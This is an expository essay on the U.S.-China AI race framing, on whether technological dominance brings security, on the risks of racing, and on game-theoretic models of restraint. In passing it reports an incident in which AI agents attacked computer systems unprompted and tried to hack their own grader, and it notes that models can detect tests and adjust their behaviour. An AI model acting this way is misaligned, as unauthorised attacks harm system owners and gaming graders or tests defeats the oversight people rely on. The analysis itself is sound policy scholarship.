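# The U.S.-China AI arms race framing and technological dominance as a measure of national security

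## What is meant by a U.S.-China AI race

The U.S.-China AI race is the common name for the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), including AI models, the chips that run them, sales to customers and military use. Since about 2017, American officials, companies and analysts have described this rivalry as a contest that one country will win. This race framing usually comes with the claim that a country is safe when it has technological dominance, meaning a large enough lead over every rival to set terms for others.

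The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement on AI, opens its introduction with the line "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." It says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that the United States and its allies must win this race as America won the space race. In a statement printed before the introduction, President Donald Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

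Trump has also put it more briefly, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with him. Trump had made a similar point in a July interview, saying that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", as covered in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026).

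These statements assert that a contest exists, that it will have a winner, that size or rank decides the winner, and that the prize includes security. A reader can accept that the rivalry exists and doubt the rest. The plan also uses more than one measure of winning. Its introduction emphasizes having the largest ecosystem, a term it doesn't define, while a later page calls for having the most powerful systems in the world and leading in their application. A country could achieve any one of these without the others. The plan's sentence about the largest ecosystem promises "military" benefits, but the version on the government's website for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, promises "security benefits" instead. The difference in wording is small, but a military benefit is a capability and security is a condition, so the claim that one leads to the other needs an argument.

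### How the official language developed

American accounts of the race often begin in July 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The U.S. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the following year. By late 2019, the commission had issued an interim report that tied AI to strategic competition with China, and the presidential candidate Andrew Yang had warned in a televised debate that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade.

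In October 2022 the Commerce Department acted on this concern by imposing export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people.

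In January 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14179 made it U.S. policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan, which the White House released that July. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order from that November, also places the country in "a race for global technology dominance", and a June 2026 cybersecurity order promises to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026).

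The aim changed over these years. In 2021 the worry was that China might catch up, the 2022 controls were meant to hold China back, the 2024 proposal was to reach a particular technology first, and since 2025 the goal has been dominance in AI as a whole. The stated relationship between dominance and security also changed. In the January 2025 order, the government pursues dominance "in order to promote" national security, prosperity and human flourishing. In Trump's statement at the front of the Action Plan, dominance is itself the security requirement, and in the June 2026 order, dominance and security appear side by side as separate goods. These differences may be accidents of drafting, but they leave open whether a lead that failed to make the country safer would count as a success.

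"AI as a whole" is also a very wide field. The January 2025 order uses the definition in an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. That includes a chatbot, a bank's fraud filter and the guidance software in a drone.

The vocabulary has become even more confusing since September 2026, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order applies the new name to whatever U.S. law already defines as AI, and gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Researchers use superintelligence for something much narrower, AI that is far more capable than people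 at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) makes the usual distinction that AGI has human-level cognitive abilities and superintelligence surpasses them. A fraud filter doesn't meet that standard, but a federal agency must now call it super intelligence. An official who speaks of a race for super intelligence may therefore mean competition to build AI that far surpasses people or just to sell more software.

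### Four contests that share the word

A race needs a way to tell who has won. The space race got one in 1961, when President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon. The introduction to the Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race but sets no comparable goal. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a guest commentary published the same day as the plan, argued that neither government had settled what winning would mean. It identified three competing answers: military supremacy, economic supremacy, and a hybrid in which a great power trades access to its AI for allegiance. The race can also be divided into four competitions, over military AI, the first AGI, the world market for chips and models, and diffusion, which is the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, public services and armed forces.

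**Military AI.** Winning the military race would mean fielding systems that let one side's forces find targets, decide and strike faster than the other's. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, collects cases from recent wars. In February 2026, American planners used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. In earlier testing, a 20-person Maven targeting cell had matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that the United States used in the Iraq war. Ukrainian drones can lock on to a moving target and finish the attack after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. These cases show that AI matters in war, but none involves Chinese forces fighting American ones, so they reveal little about which side has the advantage. The race also has no fixed end point, because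 an advantage lasts only until the opponent copies or counters it, and perhaps only a war would show how large it had been.

**The first AGI.** This is the contest that most resembles a race, because somebody would get there first. The view behind the 2024 proposal's Manhattan Project analogy is that AGI is so important that the country cannot let a rival have it first. In the most ambitious version of this view, the first country to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals. But there is no agreed test for AGI, so two countries could each claim to have won, or argue for years about whether anyone had built it. Building it first also might not secure a lasting lead. Hatz summarises a study by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) of the original Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated. Ord concluded that even with that standard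 of security, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

**The world market.** In the Action Plan, the White House says it wants American AI, "from our advanced semiconductors to our models to our applications", to become the worldwide standard, with allies building on American technology. Winning would mean gaining market share and, through it, influence over the standards other countries adopt. The commentator in AI Frontiers likens this to securing oil, in contrast to building nuclear weapons, and suggests that China may be pursuing the same goal when its companies openly release near-frontier models (those close to the most capable at the time) and undercut American sales. This kind of race has no definite end, because a company or country can hold most of a market this year and lose it over the next five. An early leader can still gain some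 lasting benefit, since standards can outlast the conditions that produced them.

The word "race" fits worst when applied to diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology, which the whole economy uses and which improves other technologies. Countries gain from such a technology by using it. In the Action Plan, the White House identifies "limited and slow adoption" as the present bottleneck, especially in large, established organisations, and singles out health care as slow. Winning would presumably mean faster productivity growth and more capable public services, yet a hospital in Ohio loses nothing when a hospital in Sichuan adopts a good diagnostic tool. But wealth pays for military power, so governments also care how their growth compares with their rivals'. The plan accordingly tells the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies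 to keep comparing AI adoption by the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries, a comparison that can continue indefinitely.

A better model may help in all four contests, but they sometimes call for opposite policies. A government that expects AI to decide a war will guard its models, restrict its chips and worry about what its customers might leak, while one that wants the world market has to sell. The goal of winning the race therefore doesn't tell an official whether to approve a shipment of chips. The commentator in AI Frontiers sees a conflict between these military and commercial aims in U.S. export decisions, and adds that the right choice depends partly on technical facts nobody yet knows. One is whether advanced AI will prove more useful to armies or to economies. If its value is mainly economic, a lead is worth something only once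 the technology has spread through the economy and, ideally, to allies, which strict secrecy would hinder. Another is how long the best models stay ahead of freely available ones. In mid-2025 the commentator put the gap at roughly half a year.

### Whether "arms race" is the right label

An arms race ordinarily means two or more states building up military capability in response to each other. The introduction to the Action Plan describes a race and uses the space race as its model, but commentary on the plan often uses the term "arms race". In The Hill's coverage of the plan, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities said, "It's an AI arms race", and the outside observers generally thought that the administration was not exaggerating the contest or its importance.

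The case against the label took shape in 2019, when Pascal and Hwang (2019) responded directly to Yang's debate line in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They wrote that machine learning is a toolbox of statistical methods that do everything from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies, and that it is far from clear what it would mean for a whole nation to be "better" at it. They wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses, but argued that those uses are one part of AI and should not govern the American approach to all of it, because a country that sees only an arms race will find it harder to talk to China about nuclear command systems or AI safety.

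Justin Sherman made a related case in an essay for the think tank New America, which the homeland security news site HSToday summarised. He objected that the phrase treats AI as a single thing when it covers very different technologies, and that it implies one country will take the gains while the other loses. That view overlooks how much the American and Chinese AI sectors depended on each other. Heather Roff, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same year, also denied that AI is a weapon, and warned that talk of an arms race could heighten the rivalry it is meant to describe.

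Scholars of arms races look for military spending that grows abnormally fast on both sides as each reacts to the other. In his 2021 essay *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre applied this stricter test and argued that military spending on AI was far too small a part of defence budgets to count as an arms race.

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the lead in AI is harder to measure than in earlier arms races. In the naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race after the Second, observers could count battleships or missiles to see who led, even if the count did not show who would fight better. There are dozens of statistics on AI but little agreement on which of them matter for strategic advantage, so a writer can support any conclusion by choosing among them. Lewis also notes that dozens of private companies are competing for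 revenue, which looks more like a business rivalry than like two states stockpiling weapons. He adds that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, though the internet changed a great deal.

Some of these objections are weaker now than when they were made. Pascal and Hwang expected that for the foreseeable future AI would only incrementally improve existing weapons, drones and battlefield awareness. Faster targeting can still be described as an improvement to an existing process, but a hundredfold cut in the staff it needs is hard to call incremental. The interdependence that Sherman described has weakened since the October 2022 controls, which were meant to cut Chinese companies off from the best chips. AI is also less of a loose bundle of technologies than it was. According to Späth, the Maven system that helped to pick targets in Iran ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's general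 chatbot. That is hard to reconcile with Lewis's remark that AI is a software tool "not easily made lethal". But it also supports his side of the dispute, because a product that both office workers and targeting officers use is a general-purpose technology, which can't be counted the way missiles can.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. Many of them prefer "technology race". She also reports that they agree the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI, citing Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022). Her evidence that scholars reject the broader label is thin, chiefly a 2019 article by Matthijs Maas. But the scholars she reviewed find the nuclear comparison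 useful enough to write about, so one might have expected them to accept the label more readily than most.

Pascal and Hwang, Sherman and Lewis all say that the competition between the United States and China is real, and Lewis adds that neither government is willing to compromise or enter security negotiations. Späth goes furthest, arguing that most countries can get adequate AI without building frontier models, but that for the United States and China the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post", with superior models, computing power and talent as key determinants in a struggle for global hegemony. But he also describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which openly available models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months. If that continues, others will soon catch up with whoever gets ahead. Späth expects the pattern to depend on a fight between firms that protect their best models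 and others that try to replicate them cheaply, so his first-past-the-post claim is better read as a forecast about that fight than as a description of the present.

Military AI is thus the only one of the four contests that could fit the definition of an arms race. Whether it already does depends on evidence that each side is building because the other is. The wars in Ukraine and Iran show that military AI is being used, but not that the United States and China are developing their programmes in response to each other.

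The danger people associate with arms races can arise without one. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened, and both end up less safe. Scharre rejected the arms race label but still worried about this, because armed forces that fear falling behind may field AI systems before testing them properly. The official American goal of unchallenged dominance makes the problem worse because, unlike wealth or a strong defense, it can belong to only one country. If Chinese leaders judged their security by the standard Trump sets at the front of the Action Plan, they would have to regard American success as a threat.

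## Whether a technological lead makes a country secure

### The case for staying ahead

The argument for American dominance depends on a prediction about how AI will develop. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI systems would soon take over AI research. Each generation would then help build the next, and progress would speed up sharply, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why people who expect this care so much about a small lead. In ordinary times, a country six months behind has slightly worse software. During an intelligence explosion, those six months could separate AI that matches skilled people from AI that far surpasses them. The gap would keep growing, because the leader's systems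 would also be better at AI research.

Aschenbrenner expected the leading country to turn its technological lead into weapons, including superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thought this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.

Anyone who accepts this prediction has to care who ends up with the advantage. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. In its policy essay *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic argues that powerful AI could do the work of these enforcers, and it cites facial recognition and biometric surveillance in Xinjiang as an early version. If the Chinese Communist Party also held a decisive advantage abroad, no outside power could undo the result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said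 in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI itself safer, because a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead for extra safety work, while countries in a close race can't stop to check their systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his remark that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his account, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference.

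In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to bring other countries to its side. If all went well, he suggested, the world might reach an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. Anthropic has since said it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use the interval to set the rules. In Senate testimony, the company's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra (2025), recommended policies to maintain "as large of a lead as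 possible".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company and an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

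*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage on China in which Amodei says that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead. If they slow down further, he argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Those projects would run the safety risks that American companies were avoiding, and even if they escaped those risks, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still wanted to keep export controls in place while Washington talked to Beijing about safety. This is a better argument than "whoever wins AI wins" because it treats a lead as time that a country can use to be careful, which gives even a government whose main fear is an AI accident a reason to want one.

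The companies that make the argument also stand to gain from it. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed his rules for the industry. Amodei wrote that frontier companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Their commercial interest is a good reason to check each step of the argument, but it doesn't make any step wrong.

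### From a better model to a safer population

A better AI model doesn't make anyone safer until someone turns it into a tool that soldiers, spies or engineers can use. The tool then has to give an advantage over an opponent who is also adapting, the advantage has to change what the opponent does, and that change has to make people safer. Advocates of seeking a technological lead often skip these steps. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policy came to focus on the fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Bauschard calls Amodei's version of the argument "an incomplete link chain" and asks what the country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long.

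Turning a model into a military capability can be slow. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought a country was unlikely to convert AI advances quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of drones and other important weapons, and robotics has progressed slowly. Bauschard adds that somebody has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Anthropic disagrees, saying a government could field a new capability in targeting, hacking or swarm coordination "in weeks, not years".

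The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. That month, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs than they had fixed in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model might have found many of those bugs just as quickly without having to manufacture anything, whereas a drone swarm requires building drones. Anthropic's estimate is therefore plausible for hacking but much less plausible for most of warfare. The company also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, in which case the country with the best model would not be the most capable one.

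Rivals can also erode a lead through theft and copying. Security specialists rate AI companies' defences on a five-level scale, whose top level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most estimates put the companies at level two or three, and they don't expect this to improve quickly. A spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, gets the model without paying for the research. A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts and of evading U.S. export controls on chips. In one smuggling case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic concludes that the American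 lead would be much longer if Washington closed these gaps. But the copying and smuggling continued through more than three years of export controls, which suggests that the gaps are hard to close.

Even a slightly inferior copy of the leader's model can be enough to deny the leader a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such an advantage may depend on how far apart two countries are. On an imaginary scale of capability, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The best reply is that an intelligence explosion could make a stolen model obsolete within months, so that the leader reached level 30 before the rival had made much use of level 16. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an intelligence explosion is also when the leader would be most likely to lose control of its systems, which would leave it with no advantage.

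Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the claim that an AI lead would let one country impose its will on another. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in a 2025 essay for the research organisation RAND that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. His view is plausible because an attacker has to destroy nearly every warhead at once, while the defender needs only a few to survive and can add decoys, move launchers or build more missiles as the threat develops. The usual reply is that people can't foresee what a superintelligence could do, and Rendall and colleagues compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.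 But this only makes the outcome uncertain, and a government would need to be very sure a disarming strike would work before risking its cities on one.

A more modest lead could still deter attacks or help in negotiations, and Anthropic expects it to do both. How much a rival would concede is less clear. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington could use the threat of throttling to bring China into a deal, but the deal would have to be mutual. Aschenbrenner imagined something closer to a surrender, in which the losing side negotiates because it has no other choice.

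If the United States got everything it wanted abroad, Americans would live under a government that no foreign power could resist and that might need far fewer of them as soldiers, police or workers. Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies to any government. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the misuse of AGI that obeys its owners as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Supporters of the entente can reply that democracies have courts, elections and a free press to restrain their leaders. That is a strong reason to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one, but a much weaker reason to create such power at all, since every future president would inherit it. Anthropic lists political stability at home, which it calls resilience, as one of four fronts in the competition with China, but sets it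 aside to write about the other three.

### Being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control

Trying to gain a lead can itself be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe three risks: a rival could overtake the country that began the race, the race could trigger a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI.

A race has at most one winner, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States, even if it is ahead now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that when one country races, its rival is more likely to race too, because it comes to believe that it must. Aschenbrenner's healthy lead depends on China not responding this way. Suppose that at their normal pace American companies would build a dangerously capable system in 36 months and Chinese companies in 42. If the Americans hurry and could finish in 24 months, they have 18 months to spend on safety, as long as China doesn't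 speed up. If China hurries too and could finish in 30 months, the American lead is back to six months and everyone has had a year less to prepare. These numbers are invented, and formal models of racing are more careful, but a real lead could shrink in the same way.

War could start by mistake. Because AI capabilities are hard to compare, two governments might each believe they would win. A government may enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent has already broken into its systems. Racing also encourages armed forces to automate, which gives leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a nuclear power losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system.

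War could also start on purpose, if one government attacked to stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The two countries could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China.

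Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal once an American victory was certain, partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage, but China's reasons for sabotage would be strongest just before that point. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a policy on this incentive. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power would deter the others from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or bomb their projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but doubt that it would last, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually remove the need for huge data centres, which are easy targets. If AI projects also became too secure to hack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

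Losing control of AI is dangerous whichever country built it. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, often without knowing why it does it, so a model that behaves well in training may behave very differently in use. Testing can't rule this out, because frontier models can often recognise a test and sometimes adjust their behaviour. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened in the United States, the country with the lead. This is to be expected, since the leader's companies are the first to run each new generation of models.

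Racing leaves less time to deal with such problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Much safety work also depends on someone being able to stop development. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the company from holding the model back.

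Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and may need AI's help with the research. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were so weak that using them to study the risks of powerful AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now that models are strong enough to learn from, he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. His critics would largely agree that the extra time is valuable, but they disagree with him about whether trying to stay ahead is a good way to get it.

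Much then depends on whether a leading country would use its lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would act as its developers intend. Trump responded to the September calls for a slowdown by saying that he wanted to keep the lead. A lead does not improve safety if the country is unwilling to give up any of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials would even accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

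### Other ways to measure security

People in this debate also mean different things by "security". *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, a 1952 article by the international relations scholar Arnold Wolfers, warned that the phrase could make almost any policy sound attractive. Wolfers distinguished security from power, which is the ability to control what others do. Security in the objective sense is the absence of threats to the things a country already values, and in the subjective sense it is the absence of fear that someone will attack them. A lead in AI is a form of power. It might reassure Americans without reducing the threats they face, or reduce the threats and leave Americans just as afraid. Wolfers also thought that security has diminishing returns, so past some point a country gives up more for it than it gains.

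A government that took his definition seriously would begin with what it wants to protect. It could measure resilience by how quickly hospitals and power companies could restore service after a cyberattack, and how many of them run software with known flaws. It could measure exposure to accidents by how often AI systems had acted against instructions, how long their developers took to notice, and whether anyone could shut the systems down. A country's rank in AI might improve or worsen these measures, but it couldn't replace them.

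*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes securitisation, in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and claims the right to take exceptional measures. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter fits this description closely, because it places AI above every other issue. Americans have only partly accepted the claim. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Trump has directed similar warnings at people who want to restrict data centres, yet state lawmakers have been introducing restrictions at a record pace. In Pennsylvania, developers who seek state permits must now make binding commitments on energy costs and environmental protection.

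A researcher using this theory would look at which rules and debates governments set aside in the name of the race. The theory doesn't show whether the threat is real. It applies equally to people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, since they too present an issue as a matter of survival and ask for exceptional measures.

Both approaches leave open whose safety counts. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994* proposed human security, which starts from individuals instead of states and has seven kinds: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. By this standard, an office worker who loses her job to AI has lost some security even if her country is winning the race. So has a Uyghur in Xinjiang whom the police track with facial recognition. Human security therefore supports Anthropic's concern about repression, but it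 also counts harm to Chinese people as a loss, whoever causes it. The political scientist Roland Paris objected in 2001 that the idea was so broad that almost anything could count as a threat, which makes it a poor guide to priorities. It is more useful for checking a particular policy, because officials can ask who would be safer and who would not.

### Code-breaking and shared weaknesses

A country can lead in attacking encryption and still be vulnerable to such attacks itself. Much of the world's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most common systems, multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone who could recover the primes could read messages meant for the key's owner. Longer numbers are harder to factor, and specialists now consider 1,024-bit keys too weak. Current standards call for at least 2,048 bits,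 so the danger is mainly to older equipment, but that equipment is vulnerable in every country that still uses it.

Suppose an American company used AI to find a faster way to break a widely used code. The United States would then have a lead in attack. But American banks, hospitals and government offices use much of the same encryption as the rest of the world, so anyone else who learned the method could use it against them. If the government kept the method secret, its spies might be able to read a rival's messages, but Americans would remain exposed to whoever discovered it next. Helping everyone repair the weakness would make both Americans and the rival safer. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a stake in both outcomes, because it breaks foreign codes and also protects American government systems.

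The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) has had trouble keeping its hacking tools secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of them, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, attackers whom the U.S. government later linked to North Korea used the tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

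Anthropic sees this kind of danger as a reason to be first. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. That is a fair point, but finding a flaw first protects the public only if somebody uses the time to repair it, as the makers of Firefox did. Repairs to encryption are slow. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology began its search for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, and the government gave itself until 2035 to move its own systems to them.

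## Formal models of racing and restraint

The arguments for and against a lead both depend on guesses about how China would respond if the United States sped up or held back. Researchers can check whether such guesses are consistent with one another by using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They specify the players, their options and how much each player values every outcome, then calculate which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium.

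A formal model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. If a researcher assumes that governments fear losing more than they fear an AI disaster, the governments in the model will usually race, but this result is not evidence of what real governments fear. Models are still useful because people who argue about racing often leave their assumptions unstated, and building even a small model can reveal which ones their conclusion needs.

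### A game with two states

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and represent how much a government values each result, with higher numbers being better.

| Payoff to each state | Basic game | Smaller prize | Catastrophe cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | −1 |
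| Lone racer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Lone restrainer | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the basic game, racing is better for the United States whatever China does. If China shows restraint, racing gives the United States a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if China races, it gives 1 instead of 0. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who call the race unavoidable usually have something like it in mind. Trust doesn't help, since a government certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

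The lone racer's prize might drop from 4 to 2, for example because the rival would soon steal or copy whatever the winner built. In that case, if the other side restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice if p is above 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the literature on AI also uses the names stag hunt, trust dilemma and coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides restrain and one in which both race.

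The same result can occur with a larger prize if racing is dangerous. In the last column the lone racer's prize is 4 again, but both states lose 2 whenever anyone races. That loss could represent a 10% chance of a disaster that each government values at −20. Restraint is then worth 3p − 2(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p − (1 − p), so restraint is again the better choice if p is above 50%.

Racing gains a state 1 point whatever its rival does. The catastrophe cost, C, counts against racing only if the rival holds back, because a rival that races creates the danger anyway. Restraint is therefore better if p, the probability that the rival holds back, is greater than 1/C. If C is below 1, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 10, restraint is better when p is above 10%. But a state that is certain its rival will race will also race, however large the cost. This assumes that a second racer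 adds no danger. If the cost were 2 with one racer and 4 with two, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast in the real competition is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

In an assurance game, the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. Officials in Washington might, for example, put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60% and hold back. After a year of speeches about how China will never stop, they put it at 40% and start to race, though nothing about AI or China has changed. Officials in Beijing notice and lower their own estimate of American restraint. Soon both countries are racing, and the speeches seem to have been right. Race framing can therefore help produce the race it describes, but only if the game is an assurance game. Whether Chinese leaders are in fact racing is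 a separate question, which has to be settled by looking at their plans and spending.

### How much safety competitors give up

Real developers can also race a little faster or slower by taking fewer or more precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice, and many later researchers have extended its model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

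A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, the team makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

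s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Precautions therefore fall as enmity rises, as more teams join, and as skill (μ) matters less compared with cutting corners.

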